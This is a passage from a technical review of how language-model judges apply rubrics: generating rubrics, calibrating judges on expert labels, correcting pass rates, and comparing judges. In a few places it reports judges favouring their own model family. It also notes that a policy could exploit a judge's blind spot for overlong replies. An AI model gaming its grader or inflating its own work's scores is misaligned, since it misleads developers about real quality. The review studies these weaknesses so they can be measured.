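These figures depend heavily on what counts as a match. Zhang and colleagues used a strict rule, under which two criteria match only if they would accept and reject essentially the same responses. They had a model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, apply the rule, and it agreed with human annotators on 79% of 200 sampled criteria. This agreement is only limited evidence that the model applied the rule well. Most generated criteria match nothing, so a program that always answered "no match" might come close to 79%, depending on the mix in the sample.

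Other studies show that matching scores can change greatly with the rule for what counts as a match. *RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) gave each pair of criteria a similarity between 0 and 1 and counted a generated criterion as hallucinated if its best match fell below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.2 increased the hallucinated share from 8.7% to 55.7%. In *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (Skalnes, Price and colleagues, 2026), changing only the prompt that defines a match lowered F1 from around 0.5 to as low as 0.1. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) uses an even looser test, which checks whether the generated rubric as a whole covers the same concerns as the original, however it divides them up. Matching scores are therefore useful for comparing rubric writers under the same matching rule, but a score means little on its own.

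A higher structural F1, meaning a closer match to the expert rubric, doesn't guarantee better choices. Among the methods in *RubricBench*, RocketEval had the highest F1, 38.3, and the *OpenRubrics* prompt had 31.5. With Gemini-3-Flash as the judge, RocketEval's rubrics led to the correct choice on 56.6% of pairs and those from the *OpenRubrics* prompt on 58.1%.

### Ranking the same responses

Dhole and Agichtein applied both tests to the same rubrics. They had Qwen3-14B write rubrics for 300 HealthBench questions in several ways, then scored a physician's answer to each question with both the generated rubric and the expert one. Their method, RubricRAG, finds the 20 most similar questions in a training set and shows the model the expert rubrics for them. The table gives two measures of resemblance to the expert rubrics and the rank correlation between the two sets of scores.

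| How the model wrote the rubric | Shared words (ROUGE-1) | Similarity of meaning | Rank correlation of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the question alone | 0.231 | 0.521 | 0.426 |
| With randomly chosen expert rubrics as examples | 0.293 | 0.548 | 0.466 |
| With expert rubrics for similar questions (RubricRAG) | 0.331 | 0.567 | 0.545 |
| After fine-tuning on expert rubrics | 0.311 | 0.481 | 0.457 |
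| After reinforcement learning | 0.311 | 0.551 | 0.331 |

RubricRAG came first on every measure, although it produced more near-duplicate criteria. Among the other methods, closer wording did not ensure better grading. Fine-tuning brought the wording closer to the experts' than random examples did, but the scores agreed slightly less. Reinforcement learning rewarded resemblance to expert rubrics more than anything else. The resulting rubrics shared more words with the experts' than those written from the question alone, but had the lowest correlation in the table.

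Dhole and Agichtein scored only one answer per question, so they computed their correlations across answers to different questions. Two later papers rank several responses to the same question, as training requires.

*GenRubric* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a rubric writer without using expert labels or human preferences at this stage. For each question, the rubric writer produces eight rubrics. A second model writes one response to fit each rubric, then scores every response under every rubric. A rubric earns a high reward if the response written for it also scores well under the other rubrics. This assumes that a narrow rubric leads to a narrow response.

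Chen and colleagues tested the GenRubric models on 700 questions with expert rubrics in healthcare, finance, law and long research reports. Eight models of very different strength answered each question. Rankings of these answers based on rubrics from the largest GenRubric model, which has 14 billion parameters, had an average rank correlation of 0.457 with rankings based on the expert rubrics. GPT-5.2 reached 0.434 without special training, and the 14-billion-parameter base model only 0.160. The trained model's rubrics put 61% of answer pairs in the same order as the expert rubrics did. They were about twice as long as GPT-5.2's, which may account for part of the model's lead over GPT-5.2.

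Agreement was much weaker among good responses. On the three responses that the expert rubric scored highest, the best GenRubric model reached a correlation of 0.209 and GPT-5.2 reached 0.171. Correlations usually fall when responses are closer in quality, but responses are also close in quality late in training, when most of them are already good. In professional fields not included in its training, the largest GenRubric model reached 0.331, compared with 0.193 for GPT-5.2.

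Tkachenko and colleagues similarly tested *Rubricon*'s method of drafting, adding and removing criteria (described in the previous section) on four benchmarks. They ranked eight models' responses to each task and compared the results with those from Shen and colleagues' recursive decomposition. GPT-5.1 wrote the rubrics for both methods.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Criteria per expert rubric | Criteria per Rubricon rubric | Correlation, decomposition | Correlation, Rubricon |
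|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProfBench (professional work) | 28 | 30.5 | 41.9 | 0.394 | 0.424 |
| ACE (consumer tasks) | 80 | 7.4 | 25.0 | 0.316 | 0.385 |
| PRBench (finance and law) | 656 | 16.6 | 38.8 | 0.497 | 0.516 |
| HealthBench | 1,704 | 14.7 | 23.4 | 0.365 | 0.388 |
| Average | | | | 0.393 | 0.428 |

The lead on ProfBench could easily be chance, since it rests on 28 tasks and each correlation has a standard error of about 0.08. Both methods also received an expert's step-by-step reasoning on PRBench and an expert-written answer on HealthBench, so those results do not show what a model can do with the prompt alone.

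Much of Rubricon's advantage over a single draft may come from broader coverage. A single draft by GPT-5.1 had an average correlation of 0.359. Pooling all the criteria from five drafts, including duplicates, raised the correlation to 0.402 but used 103 criteria per task. Rubricon reached 0.428 with 32 criteria per task.

### Editing a response to satisfy a rubric

A rank correlation depends on which responses the researchers happen to compare, and it doesn't show what would happen if a developer used the generated rubric to improve a model. Skalnes and colleagues therefore change the responses themselves. A model edits a response as little as possible so that it meets every generated criterion, and a judge then scores it with the expert rubric. The measure of success is

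$$Q^{+}=\frac{\text{expert criteria met after the edit}-\text{expert criteria met before}}{\text{expert criteria not met before}}.$$

If a response misses four expert criteria and editing it to meet every generated criterion leads to a net gain of one expert criterion, the result is 0.25. In the reverse test, the response is edited to fail every generated criterion, and the result is the share of the expert criteria it met before that it now fails.

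Skalnes and colleagues applied this to 105 HealthBench questions answered by GPT-5.6-Terra. Meeting all the criteria written by Qwen3.8-27B did not raise the answers' scores under the expert rubrics, and meeting all those written by Opus 5 raised them slightly. But failing the generated criteria lowered the expert scores substantially. On this task, generated rubrics were much better at detecting that an answer had become worse than at indicating how to improve it. The matching and ranking tests, which gave all three rubric writers middling results, did not reveal this difference.

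The training experiment by Tkachenko and colleagues seems to suggest the opposite. After training on Rubricon's rubrics, Qwen3.5-9B scored 20.5% higher on new HealthBench questions graded with the physicians' own criteria. The two results may be compatible, because a small model has many basic faults that any sensible rubric would catch, while GPT-5.6-Terra probably lacks most of them. Rubricon's access to expert answers may also have helped.

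### Whether newer generators narrow the gap

GenRubric and Rubricon achieve modestly higher rank correlations than a single prompt to a strong model. On RubricBench, Rubricon has barely improved agreement with human preferences. It agreed with them 59.8% of the time, and an agent that could choose its own procedure for writing rubrics reached 59.3%. Tkachenko and colleagues counted only comparisons in which the two scores differed by more than 0.10, which excluded about half of them. The judges with expert rubrics scored 73% to 85% when all pairs were counted.

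*Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports almost closing the gap between generated and expert rubrics. The method collects criteria that separate preferred from rejected responses in a large dataset of human preferences, concentrating on pairs that the current criteria get wrong or barely get right. A small trained selector then picks six criteria for each new prompt. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the method scored 82.8% on RubricBench, compared with 83.1% for expert rubrics and 59.0% for rubrics the judge wrote itself.

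The training data came from HelpSteer3, which is also one of the sources of RubricBench. Sun and colleagues removed the 4.86% of examples that shared a sequence of 13 words with a test set, but this filter misses reworded copies. The remaining examples also still show what HelpSteer3's annotators tend to prefer. The result is good evidence that human preferences can supply criteria that a model misses on its own, but it would be more convincing on hard pairs from an unrelated source. The generated rubrics also remained weak on safety, at 83.8% compared with 92.5% for expert rubrics.

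### Other rubrics may be just as valid

All these comparisons treat the expert rubric as the standard, but another expert might have written a different one. A generated criterion that matches nothing in the expert rubric could be a good criterion that the expert left out, so "hallucination rate" is a misleading name for the share of generated criteria without a match.

Experts write different rubrics for the same task. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), people who independently wrote rubrics for the same business cases produced 10.7 criteria on average, and pairs of their rubrics differed in length by an average of 3.6 criteria. On one case, the same answer scored anywhere from 0% to 100% depending on whose rubric was used. After writing their own rubrics, the graders rated all the automated ones acceptable or mainly acceptable.

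*Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) compares how clinicians' rubrics and model-written rubrics rank the same medical notes. It uses Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. In the first four experiments, the median tau was 0.47 to 0.57 between two clinicians and 0.34 to 0.44 between a clinician and a model. In the last three, it was 0.38 to 0.43 between clinicians and 0.42 to 0.46 between a clinician and a model. By then the notes had improved and become more similar, which made them harder to rank. Since clinicians agree only partly with each other, perfect agreement with a clinician is the wrong target for a generated rubric.

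Expert criteria can also be wrong. *Position: Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (2026) checked the criteria of HealthBench Professional, a related benchmark, against medical guidelines. Of 985 clinical criteria, 881 had support in the relevant guideline and 28 contradicted it. A model did most of the checking, with an estimated error rate of up to 3%. Tkachenko and colleagues left the chemistry tasks out of their test because some expert criteria were vague or demanded inconsistent numerical precision. When they turned the differences between a response and an expert's answer into new criteria, those criteria tended to penalise valid alternatives.

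This objection seriously weakens the matching test, and a rank correlation of 0.4 or 0.5 is hard to interpret without a second expert's rubric for comparison. It explains much less of the results on RubricBench, where the standard is which response people preferred. A different but equally valid rubric should usually lead to the same choice. People using the generated rubrics chose correctly only 61% of the time, so many of those rubrics were probably worse than the experts' rubrics, not just different from them.

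A developer can separate the two possibilities on a modest sample of prompts. Two experts each write a rubric independently, and the agreement between their rankings shows how much to expect from a generated rubric. An expert then reads the unmatched criteria and marks each as useful, irrelevant or wrong. Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts review and improve every automatically generated rubric, which they expect to take far less time than writing one from scratch.

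## Calibrating the judge's verdicts on expert labels

An expert's rubric helps only if the judge applies it correctly. On RubricBench, judges chose the preferred response less often than people did, even when both used the same expert rubrics. Developers find such errors by comparing the judge's verdicts with expert labels. They can then revise the rubric or the prompt, fit the judge's scores to the human scale, or leave the judge unchanged and correct the pass rates it reports.

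### The procedure

The cases should come from real use, because a judge's error rates depend on what it reads. A judge that does well on tidy questions about blood tests may do worse when a patient pastes in half a laboratory report and asks three things at once. A random sample shows how often the judge is right in ordinary use. If the graded system is good, though, the sample will contain few failures, and the estimate of false credit will rest on few labels. In the invented table in the first section, the judge accepted 14 of the 20 criteria that the experts marked "not met". A rate of 70% from 20 labels has a standard error of about 10 points, and 200 such labels would reduce it to about 3. The developer can get more of these labels by adding responses that will probably fail, such as those of a weaker model, and can report the results for them separately from the random sample. A weaker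 model's faults may be easier to spot than those of the graded system, so the added cases can make the judge look more accurate than it is.

Several experts then label the same cases independently, following written rules for doubtful ones. *DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that write research reports, had ten PhD-level annotators mark whether each report contained the knowledge that a criterion asked for. The report had to state that knowledge explicitly or paraphrase it clearly, with its qualifications. Mentioning the topic did not count, and annotators could not fill gaps from their own knowledge. When annotators disagreed, a third one settled the label by rereading the relevant passages. Before disagreements were settled, Cohen's kappa between annotators was 0.841 over 3,695 report-criterion pairs. Agreement has to be measured at that stage because each pair has only one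 label afterwards.

Agreement among experts gives the judge a baseline and also tests the rubric. If two physicians often disagree on "explains the reading clearly", the criterion is probably too vague, and a better judge will not fix that.

The developer next splits the cases into a tuning set and a test set. All responses to one question go in the same set, because a judge whose prompt was adjusted on three answers to a question has an advantage on the fourth. The developer uses only the tuning set to revise the criteria, the prompt or the choice of model, and measures the agreement to be published on the test set, which should be used once. If ten versions of a prompt were each right on 80% of verdicts on average, their scores on 200 test verdicts would still differ by chance, and the best could easily score 83% or 84%. A developer who picked that version and published its score would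 be tuning on the test set and overstating the judge's agreement with the experts.

### Agreement on single criteria

Deep research agents search the web and write reports that are hard to grade because they can run to thousands of words. For *RESEARCHRUBRICS*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 101 research questions with 2,593 criteria, all written by people. Nine annotators graded 303 reports by agents from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity, marking each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all released in 2025, graded the same reports as judges.

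The judges' macro-F1 against the annotators was 0.72 to 0.76 when "partially satisfied" was counted as "not satisfied", and 0.53 to 0.57 with all three labels. Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to tell reports apart. However, part of the drop comes from the number of labels. If the labels are equally common, random guessing gives a macro-F1 of 0.50 with two labels and 0.33 with three. From those baselines, the judges covered about half of the distance to perfect agreement with two labels and about a third with three. Yes-or-no verdicts still agree better with the annotators, but by less than the raw scores suggest.

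Sharma and colleagues put the best human agreement at least 12 to 17 points above the judges'. They also note that their judges beat the macro-F1 of 0.709 that HealthBench reports for its judge, GPT-4.1, another 2025 model. That comparison is weak evidence of which judge is better, because physicians' criteria for a clinical conversation may be harder to apply than criteria for a consumer report, and the physicians may agree less with one another.

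The wording of the criteria also mattered. Many criteria include short examples of what would meet them, and removing these lowered macro-F1 by 1 to 3 points with two labels. When a language model rewrote the criteria with more explanation and examples, macro-F1 fell by 19 to 22 points, to between 0.51 and 0.56, hardly better than guessing. Sharma and colleagues attribute the fall to shifts in meaning and emphasis. The annotators had used the original wording, so a judge that applied a rewritten criterion perfectly could still disagree with the label. When a rubric changes during calibration, the old labels remain valid only if the criteria keep the same meaning. After a substantial rewrite, experts need to label at least a sample again.

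*ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) provides expert labels for professional work. Thirty-eight people with a doctorate, an MBA or equivalent experience set its 80 tasks in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting. Each expert wrote 15 to 60 criteria for a task, then graded three models' responses against them, answering yes or no with a short justification. Reviewers marked 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement at some stage. To check the labels, two more experts in the same field graded 1,127 of the 7,347 response-criterion pairs. Agreement between the raters, measured by Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters), was 0.912.

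Tkachenko and colleagues compared four judges' verdicts with these labels on over 3,400 pairs before choosing a judge for *Rubricon*. They tried their own prompt and ProfBench's, both of which showed the judge only the response and one criterion, not the original task.

| Judge | Year of release | Kappa, Rubricon prompt | Kappa, ProfBench prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 2025 | 0.581 | 0.549 |
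| GPT-5.2 | 2025 | 0.560 | 0.556 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2026 | 0.556 | 0.533 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2026 | 0.580 | 0.582 |

The judges differ far less from one another than from the experts' 0.912. Using a newer model or a different prompt changed kappa by no more than about 0.05. GPT-5 mini did as well as any of the four, although it is the smallest and oldest or close to it, so waiting for the next model may not be enough. Its verdicts over eight runs agreed on 97.2% of criteria, so it mostly repeats the same mistakes, and a majority vote over repeated runs would remove few of them.

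Who supplies the labels matters even more. Tkachenko and colleagues had people without the relevant expertise regrade 367 of the criteria. These graders agreed with the expert labels 64.0% of the time (kappa 0.281), while GPT-5 mini agreed with them 72.5% of the time (kappa 0.455) on the same criteria. Calibrating a judge for financial analysis on labels from general crowd workers would probably make it worse.

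A judge can also be fair on average and still favour one company's models. Wang and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty from the judge's macro-F1. For each of the three models whose responses they graded, they subtract the experts' pass rate from the judge's. This difference equals the share of criteria wrongly passed minus the share wrongly failed. The penalty is the highest of the three differences minus the lowest. If the judge's pass rate is 5 points too high for one model, 1 point too low for another and somewhere in between for the third, the penalty is 6 points. A judge that is equally lenient to all three models is not penalised, because equal leniency doesn't affect how they compare.

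After this deduction, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 78.2 and GPT-4.1, which answered without reasoning first, scored 75.4. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, came within 1.5 points of Gemini and cost $0.50 for the whole test, compared with $41.46 for Gemini. More reasoning generally brought a judge's verdicts closer to the experts' but also tended to increase the bias towards responses by OpenAI's o3.

### Revising the rubric until it matches the experts

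*GrowLoop* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2026) automated the revision step. Its system grades how human-like an assistant's replies are in open-ended conversation, a quality that people recognise quickly but find hard to put into criteria. Three experts independently rate each reply as 0 (fatal), 1 (poor) or 2 (good).

On a later set of 712 replies, all three experts gave the same rating to only 364, or 51.1%. They disagreed about length and tone, what the user was feeling, and whether the assistant should offer advice at all. For example, one expert found a brief reply cold, while another found it tactful. Lin and colleagues argue that such differences are legitimate, so they require the judge to match the experts only when the experts agree. In other cases, its verdict need only be one that a reasonable person could give.

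The tuning set consisted of 50 seed conversations with four replies each, chosen because the experts were unanimous about all 200 replies. Every mismatch with these labels therefore points to a fault in the judge, and the judge is not revised to fit one expert's taste.

An AI agent first studies rubrics from existing benchmarks to see how they are built. It then works out why the experts preferred some replies to others and drafts two rubrics. The safety rubric lists faults that sink a reply outright, such as an invented fact. The quality rubric has 18 weighted dimensions, each with a scale from 1 to 5 and a description of what the scores look like. A reply with a fatal fault scores 0, and any other reply gets its quality score. The system then revises each rubric separately in a loop:

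1. The judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, grades the seed replies with the current rubric.
2. The system computes the judge's agreement with the experts and lists the disagreements.
3. An agent looks for a cause in the rubric that explains several disagreements at once.
4. The agent revises the rubric. It changes the definition of a dimension before it touches the description of a score, and it adds special rules only as a last resort.

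The loop stops when agreement reaches 90% for the safety rubric or 85% for the quality rubric.

One revision began with a seed conversation in which a user rejects the assistant's attempts to talk five times in a row, and a model replies that it understands, will stop talking and will quietly keep the user company. The experts rated this reply 1, but the judge gave it 2. The agent traced the error to the length dimension, which tested whether the content was relevant to the topic, and changed the test to whether the user had asked for the content. The new wording corrected the verdict on this conversation and on a second one that Lin and colleagues had constructed with the same pattern but different words.

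With only 50 conversations, an agent could easily reach the thresholds by writing a rule for each mistake. Several safeguards discourage this. In the leave-one-out check, the system sets aside the case that prompted an edit and keeps the edit only if it resolves other disagreements of the same type. A length cap limits the rubric's character count, and the agent must offset any addition by deleting something else. For the quality rubric, one agent proposes a change, another questions whether it will generalise, and a third reconciles them. These safeguards offer less protection against overfitting to patterns that all 50 conversations share, because the other disagreements in the leave-one-out check come from the same 50.

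The safety rubric reached 91.5% after six rounds, and the quality rubric rose from 65.4% to 86.6% over ten. Lin and colleagues then also had Claude Opus 4.6 apply the finished rubrics. Both judges date from early 2026.

| Agreement with the experts on | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal faults (200 replies) | 95.3% | 96.2% |
| Quality (133 replies without a fatal fault) | 85.7% | 81.8% |
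| Combined rating | 86.0% | 83.6% |

All of these figures come from the seed replies that the system used for tuning. The loop runs until agreement passes the threshold, so Gemini's scores partly reflect the stopping rule. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 are somewhat more informative because that model played no part in the revisions. Its agreement on quality was only about four points lower than Gemini's, so the rubric does not seem to depend on one judge's reading of it, although it would not have met the 85% threshold with Claude as the judge. The baseline for the safety figures is 66.5%, since a judge that never reported a fatal fault would agree with the experts on 133 of the 200 replies. Some of the percentages, such as 95.3%, do not correspond to a whole number of the 200 replies, so they may be averages over several runs.

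Lin and colleagues compare GrowLoop with other methods on new cases, but they give no separate agreement rate comparable to the 86%. They formed 355 pairs from the 364 unanimous replies and asked each method which reply was better or whether the two were equal. GrowLoop matched the experts on 78% of pairs, the next-best methods on 58%, and a judge without a rubric on 25%. Most of GrowLoop's lead came from recognising ties. On pairs where the experts had a preference, it scored 87%, and ICAI, which derives principles from preference data, scored 85%.

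The test may favour GrowLoop. The test cases come from a set of 500 generated conversations that the system kept revising until the rubric's own scores ranked four models in the expected order. Conversations chosen this way probably suit the rubric better than ordinary ones would.

Leaving out contested replies also removes almost half of the material. When two experts give one rating and the third gives another, even an ideal judge matches a randomly chosen expert only two times in three. Over all 712 replies, an ideal judge's agreement could not exceed about 84%. For the contested replies, the paper offers two worked examples and no measurement. In one, all three experts gave passing or good ratings to a reply that made a diagnosis and discouraged the user from seeing a doctor, and the judge objected. The example suggests that a judge can sometimes catch what experts overlook, so somebody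 should read the disagreements before counting them all as the judge's errors.

### Fitting scores to the human scale

A judge can rank essays sensibly and still score them too strictly, too leniently, or too close to the middle of the scale. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes Rulers, a three-stage system that corrects this without retraining the judge or revising the rubric along the way.

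In the first stage, a model turns the human rubric into a checklist with rules about what evidence each item needs. The system then locks the checklist, so the judge uses the same one for every text in the task. In the second stage, the judge marks each item as absent (0), partly present (1) or clearly present (2) and quotes supporting sentences. A program checks that the quotes occur in the text. The marks for each trait, such as organisation, are then combined into a trait score. Suppose an essay gets 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0 on five items about organisation. It has 6 of 10 points, which on a scale from 1 to 6 gives a score of 1 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.

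The third stage uses 200 texts with human scores. A ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients so that it does not fit chance patterns in a small sample, predicts the human score from the trait scores, their squares and products, and signs of the judge's uncertainty. This gives each text a provisional score $z$. The final score is

$$\hat y=F_Y^{-1}\big(F_Z(z)\big),$$

rounded to a valid score. $F_Z(z)$ is the share of the 200 texts whose provisional score is no higher than $z$, and $F_Y^{-1}$ finds the human score at the same position in the human distribution. If an essay's provisional score is at the 70th percentile, and the human raters gave 3 or less to 60% of essays and 4 or less to 85%, the essay gets a 4. The system then applies the same regression and mapping, unchanged, to all new texts.

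Hong and colleagues measured agreement on held-out texts with quadratic weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement like Cohen's kappa but weights each error by the square of its size. A score two points off therefore counts four times as much as a score one point off. The judges were models from 2024, and the table shows results for GPT-4o-mini. To separate the effect of the fitting from that of the checklist, Hong and colleagues also applied the same fitting to a judge that read the rubric and gave one overall score.

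| Texts | One overall score | One overall score, fitted | Rulers |
|---|---|---|---|
| School essays (1–6) | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Essays by learners of English (3–15) | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Summaries (1–7) | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Descriptions of structured data (3–9) | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

The middle column is the fair comparison because there the simple judge is also fitted to human scores. On the two sets of essays, fitting alone accounts for about a third of the gain and the detailed checklist for the rest. A monotone mapping can raise or lower scores but cannot reverse the order of two essays, so it cannot fix a judge that ranks them badly.

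On summaries, the advantage of Rulers over the fitted simple judge is within the margin of error and depends on having enough labels. With 50 labelled summaries, Rulers scored 0.28 and the simple judge 0.36, but with 50 labelled school essays, Rulers scored 0.69. A regression with many inputs needs more examples than one with a single input, so a developer with a few dozen labels may do better to fit one overall score.

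It is unclear which stage matters most. Removing the lock, the evidence or the final mapping lowered agreement on all four sets, but for the school essays the drops were no larger than the uncertainty in the reduced versions' scores. The choice of checklist seems to matter little. When Hong and colleagues generated five checklists from the same rubric, the standard deviation of kappa was 0.02 or less. All these checklists still inherit the human rubric's faults, and a new scoring scale or a very different kind of text requires new labels.

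### Correcting a pass rate for known errors

With yes-or-no verdicts, a developer often only needs to know what share of criteria a model really meets. That requires no change to the judge if its error rates are known. The formula rearranges the relation behind Collot and colleagues' case for balanced accuracy:

$$\text{true rate}=\frac{\text{judged rate}-\text{false-credit rate}}{\text{true-credit rate}-\text{false-credit rate}}$$

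The true-credit rate is the share of truly met criteria that the judge accepts. The false-credit rate here is the share of unmet criteria that it accepts, not the share of all verdicts. For the invented judge in the first section, the rates are 76/80 = 0.95 and 14/20 = 0.70. That judge marked 90% of the criteria as met, so the formula gives (0.90 − 0.70) / (0.95 − 0.70) = 80%, the same share the experts found.

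Suppose further training raises the judged rate to 92%. The corrected rate is then (0.92 − 0.70) / 0.25, or 88%, so the 2-point gain in the judged rate reflects a real gain of 8 points.

Errors grow by the same factor, so with a denominator of 0.25, a 1-point error in the judged rate becomes a 4-point error in the result. The false-credit rate is also uncertain because it is estimated from 20 labels for unmet criteria. Moving it by one standard error in either direction gives a corrected rate between 80% and 91%. With 400 such labels, the range would shrink to between 87% and 89%. The closer the two rates are, the more labels the correction needs, and when they are equal, the judge's verdicts give no information about whether the criteria were met.

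The formula also works only on averages. It cannot identify which criteria the judge wrongly accepted, and if the same error rates apply to every response, it does not change how the responses rank. A developer can therefore use it to report a model's pass rate, but applying it to training scores would not change which responses the policy learns to favor.

The greatest danger is that the error rates were measured on the old responses, and training can change them. If the false-credit rate has risen from 0.70 to 0.80, a judged rate of 92% implies a true rate of (0.92 − 0.80) / (0.95 − 0.80) = 80%, the same as before training. The judged rate would also be 92% if the model had improved and the error rates had stayed the same, so distinguishing the two cases requires expert labels on the new responses.

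## Checking whether different judges give the same verdicts

Expert labels are expensive, so developers often instead compare a judge with another judge or with itself. Four such comparisons are easy to confuse because the result of each can be reported as "agreement".

| What the developer changes | What stays fixed | What the result can show |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the same judge grades again) | Judge, rubric, responses | How much of a verdict is random |
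| The judge | Rubric, responses | Whether different models apply the criteria in the same way |
| The rubric writer | Judge, responses | How far scores depend on which model wrote the criteria |
| The model that wrote the responses | Judge, rubric | Whether the judge is too generous to its own model family |

High agreement in any of these comparisons doesn't show that the verdicts are right, since two judges can make the same mistake.

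### The same judge run twice

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a judge can reach different verdicts on the same response. Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 grade 30 answers five times each in *SWE Atlas*, a benchmark of 284 programming tasks for AI agents. All five runs agreed on 99.2% of 510 criteria, and the average kappa between runs was 0.983. Experts had written the criteria as separate yes-or-no checks, and reviewers had removed those that at least two of three experts found invalid, ambiguous or too prescriptive.

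Verdicts can vary more on scales with several levels. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports a spot check in which two runs of GPT-5.6 Luna gave the same verdict on 71 of 82 items (87%) from datasets that mostly use such scales. Developers can use repeated runs to check whether a small gap between two models could be noise.

### Different judges on the same rubric

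Raghavendra and colleagues also had Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 grade the same responses. Across 1,306 verdicts, kappa between pairs of judges ranged from 0.739 to 0.837. Changing the judge therefore seems to affect the verdicts far more than rerunning the same judge.

In a separate comparison with 200 human verdicts, kappa was 0.78 for Gemini 3 Pro, 0.84 for GPT-5 and 0.88 for Opus 4.5, which became the benchmark's judge. The larger test used later versions of these three models, so this comparison doesn't validate its judges. The responses came from Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, so those two judges were partly grading their own work. With 200 verdicts, the difference between 0.84 and 0.88 could also be chance.

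Even modest disagreement between judges matters here, because an answer passes only if it meets every required criterion. If two judges disagreed at random on 10% of criteria, they would agree on all ten criteria of a ten-criterion rubric only 35% of the time. Raghavendra and colleagues recommend keeping the judge's version fixed and comparing only scores from the same judge.

Changing the judge can alter a conclusion even when the ranking stays the same. In the *Autorubric* experiments, Rao and Callison-Burch had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini-3-Flash grade three research agents. Both judges put Google's agent first and OpenAI's second. Google's lead was 7 points under Sonnet, which was statistically significant (p = 0.003), and 4 points under Gemini-3-Flash, which was not (p = 0.219). The two judges disagreed on 27.9% of the criteria about critical analysis, compared with 14% to 15% of those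 about depth or listing items.

The subject matters too. In their GER-Eval test, Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026, *Learning to Judge*) had five models from 2024 write criteria and apply them to chat replies, dialogue, news summaries and summaries of biomedical papers. To check how consistently each model applied its own criteria, they compared its scores with and without worked examples in the prompt, a harder test than rerunning the same prompt.

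Siro and colleagues conclude that models apply their own criteria consistently and interpret them better than human-written ones, but their figures support the second claim poorly. Averaged over all models and datasets, the two sets of scores matched 69% of the time with self-written criteria, with a correlation of 0.71, and 71% of the time with human-written criteria, with a correlation of 0.76.

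Scores diverged more when several models applied one model's criteria. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement among any number of raters, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. Each range covers the criteria in a rubric.

| Criteria written by | Dialogue | Biomedical summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.73 to 0.81 | −0.04 to 0.16 |
| GPT-4o | 0.39 to 0.78 | −0.11 to 0.18 |

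Siro and colleagues attribute the collapse on biomedical summaries to differences in factual knowledge. A lack of variation in the scores may also have contributed. GPT-4o gave matching scores to 92% of these summaries with and without examples, yet the correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.53, which suggests that most summaries got nearly the same score. Chance-corrected agreement is often low when scores vary so little. Even with human-written criteria, the models' scores on biomedical summaries had correlations of only −0.09 to 0.30 with human scores, compared with 0.77 to 0.82 on dialogue.

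### Rubrics written by different models

GER-Eval also found that the criteria, and how much judges agreed on them, varied with the model that wrote the rubric. For dialogue, GPT-4o wrote criteria for depth, creativity and humour, while Llama wrote criteria for fluency and understanding of context. Both wrote criteria with the same names for coherence, relevance and engagement, but the judges agreed more on Llama's versions of all three. For relevance, alpha was 0.73 with Llama's version and 0.53 with GPT-4o's.

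Who writes the rubric probably matters less when people have already decided what to measure. Hong and colleagues' five checklists, all based on one human rubric, gave almost the same results.

### A judge grading its own model family

A judge shows self-preference when it scores its own model's responses higher than they deserve. Measuring this requires an outside standard, since a model may rate its own answers highly because they are good.

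*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) measures how often judges give undeserved credit, using criteria with objectively correct verdicts. In the worst case, GPT-5 was 20 times more likely to overrate its own responses than those of unrelated models. Judges also favored other models in their own family. The bias was considerably weaker with rubrics than when the judge chose between two responses, but objective criteria did not remove it.

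Most medical answers have no such objective standard. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) instead compares the rank a judge gives its own answer with the rank that outside judges give the same answer. A Qwen model's answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments, yet the model ranked them higher than the outside judges did. A judge can thus be biased towards its own answers without ranking them first. Telling the judges which model had written each answer made the bias about 8% smaller, so hiding the names offers little protection against it.

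Comparing a judge with other models can't detect a bias that they all share, such as a preference for AI-written work over human work. One automated reviewer of scientific papers has shown this preference.

### Which reliability measures to report

Rao and Callison-Burch recommend reporting agreement for each criterion, with a measure that fits the type of answer. Their Autorubric software calculates Cohen's kappa for yes-or-no criteria and unordered categories. For scales, it uses quadratic weighted kappa and the share of verdicts within one level of the label. For total scores, it adds rank correlation and the average amount by which the judge is too generous or too strict.

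They demonstrate these measures on 100 invented chatbot conversations. A language model wrote both the conversations and the reference labels, so the results are useful for showing how the measures work but are weaker evidence of the judge's accuracy. On the four criteria with scales, Gemini-3-Flash matched the reference level exactly in 38% to 58% of cases and came within one level in 85% to 93%. A developer who saw only the exact-match rates might discard a judge whose errors are mostly small.

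The judge matched 81% of the labels for reply length. It recognised 70% of the replies labelled too short but only 14% of those labelled too long. In training, a policy could exploit that weakness by writing longer and longer answers. Reports should give the error rate for each label as well as the overall agreement.

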